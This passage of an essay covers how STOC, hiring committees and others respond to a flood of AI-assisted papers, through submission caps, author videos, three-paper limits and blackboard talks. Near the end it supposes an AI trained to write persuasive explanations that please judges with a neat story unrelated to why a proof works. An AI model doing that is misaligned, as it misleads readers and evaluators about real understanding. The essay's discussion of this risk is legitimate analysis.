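STOC drew about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665, just over twice the earlier number. This count predates the 16 November video deadline, so it does not show how many authors failed to send a video.

The rules did not keep submissions down to their old level, and the limit of five papers per author could not have done so alone. In principle, 333 people writing alone could submit 1,665 papers without breaking it. A prolific author can also leave her name off a sixth paper and let a co-author submit it. The limit restrains people who would otherwise submit ten papers each, but it does not stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one each. The total might have been higher without the rules. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS,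 rose by 50 and 66 per cent, but authors had several more weeks with the latest models before STOC's deadline on 2 November.

The video is a better test of understanding, but the committee worries about speakers who cannot answer basic questions, and nobody can question a recording. An author could learn a script that a model had written. Watching the videos also takes a lot of time. 1,665 videos of 20 to 30 minutes each last between 555 and 833 hours in total. If three committee members watched each one, every member would spend roughly 17 to 25 hours on videos before reading any papers.

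Nobody can yet say whether the rules select better papers, because authors will not hear the committee's decisions until 1 February 2027. The committee calls the rules experiments. FOCS, the other leading conference, has not decided what to do. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is collecting opinions until 4 January on possible changes for 2027, but it is not binding.

### Three papers and a blackboard

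Hiring committees could reduce the flood of papers by limiting how many they consider. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty recommending that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends testing more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands the works, for instance by asking for a talk at the blackboard.

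If committees keep to this limit, a candidate gains nothing from a fourth recent paper and can spend the time understanding the first three. Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that much of Europe already works this way. The German and Dutch research funders judge applicants on a few attached papers, and the UK applies the same principle when it evaluates universities. Every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. These rules predate the current flood of AI-generated papers, so they show that a limit is practical, but not that it works against such papers.

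A committee can easily evade the limit, because applicants also send a full list of publications and somebody will count them. Huiberts has met colleagues who do this, and finds that reminding them of their institution's commitments embarrasses them into silence. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate for a single paper, but he is not sure that someone always read it.

A candidate could also submit three spectacular results that came almost entirely from a model. Fortnow doubts that disclosures would reveal this, because people will word them carefully once committees use them to judge candidates. He thinks recommendation letters have become less informative too, since many now seem AI-generated. The blackboard talk is therefore the most important part of the statement. A model cannot give the talk for the candidate, and the committee can ask why a simpler approach fails,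 which it cannot do with a STOC video.

Under the cut-off date, someone who published 20 papers before July 2026 can show all of them, but a student who began research that autumn can show only three. It is reasonable to treat older papers as better evidence of ability, but the rule is strictest for people who have the fewest papers to show.

Fortnow names no department that has adopted the statement. NYU asks applicants in computer science for three of their most significant publications, software or research products on its *JOB OPENINGS* page, but such requests are common enough that this is poor evidence of the statement's influence. In Britain, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences has listed research assessment and publication among its priorities, according to Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, but listing them does not change any rules. Any effect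 on who gets hired will not appear before the current round of appointments ends in 2027.

The Harvard report also suggests that hiring departments could accept research statements that leave out the applicant's future plans, so that a student would not have to describe her best idea to dozens of committees. But the committees would then lose their best evidence of whether she can choose a good problem, and Tao thinks that finding one is now the scarce step in research.

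### Who decides what counts as insight?

Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. A panel that judges insight may favour its friends, its own field or a fashionable style, and a company that loses will have grounds to complain. Sanderson concedes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", but replies that human understanding is a vaguer goal than proof, so anyone who cares about it has to accept vaguer measures. He also chose the word "motivated" because it is easier to check than "lucid". A reader can check whether an explanation makes clear where each new idea comes from.

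That is a fair reply for hiring. Committees and journals have always had to decide which correct proofs were interesting, and Braverman would say that mathematicians should keep exactly those decisions for themselves. The reply is less convincing for an insight race between very valuable companies, because the judges would face far more pressure than a hiring committee does. A panel could make its task more objective by giving an explanation to specialists who had not seen the proof, then testing whether they could reconstruct the proof or solve a related problem.

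The second objection, that AI could learn to write explanations that satisfy any panel, may be harder to answer. If the explanations are good, Tao gets much of what his label is meant to achieve, but young mathematicians who had hoped to earn credit by writing them lose that opportunity. Explanations that are only persuasive would be worse. Sanderson wants readers to feel that they could have discovered an idea themselves, and a model trained to please readers might produce that feeling with a neat story that has little to do with why the proof works. Dana Moshkovitz, whose messages Aaronson published, could judge Astra's account of the Unique Games proof because she had worked on the problem for years, but most readers don't have that experience.

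Some of the proposals meet this objection by examining people instead of texts. The Harvard report says that authors should understand a paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, and that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this. The STOC video and the blackboard talk test that understanding. These tests will probably outlast any rule that rewards good writing, but they apply only to people who want a job or a place at a conference. STOC would have rejected OpenAI's paper on unit distances because it lists no human author, but OpenAI would still have received press coverage for the result.
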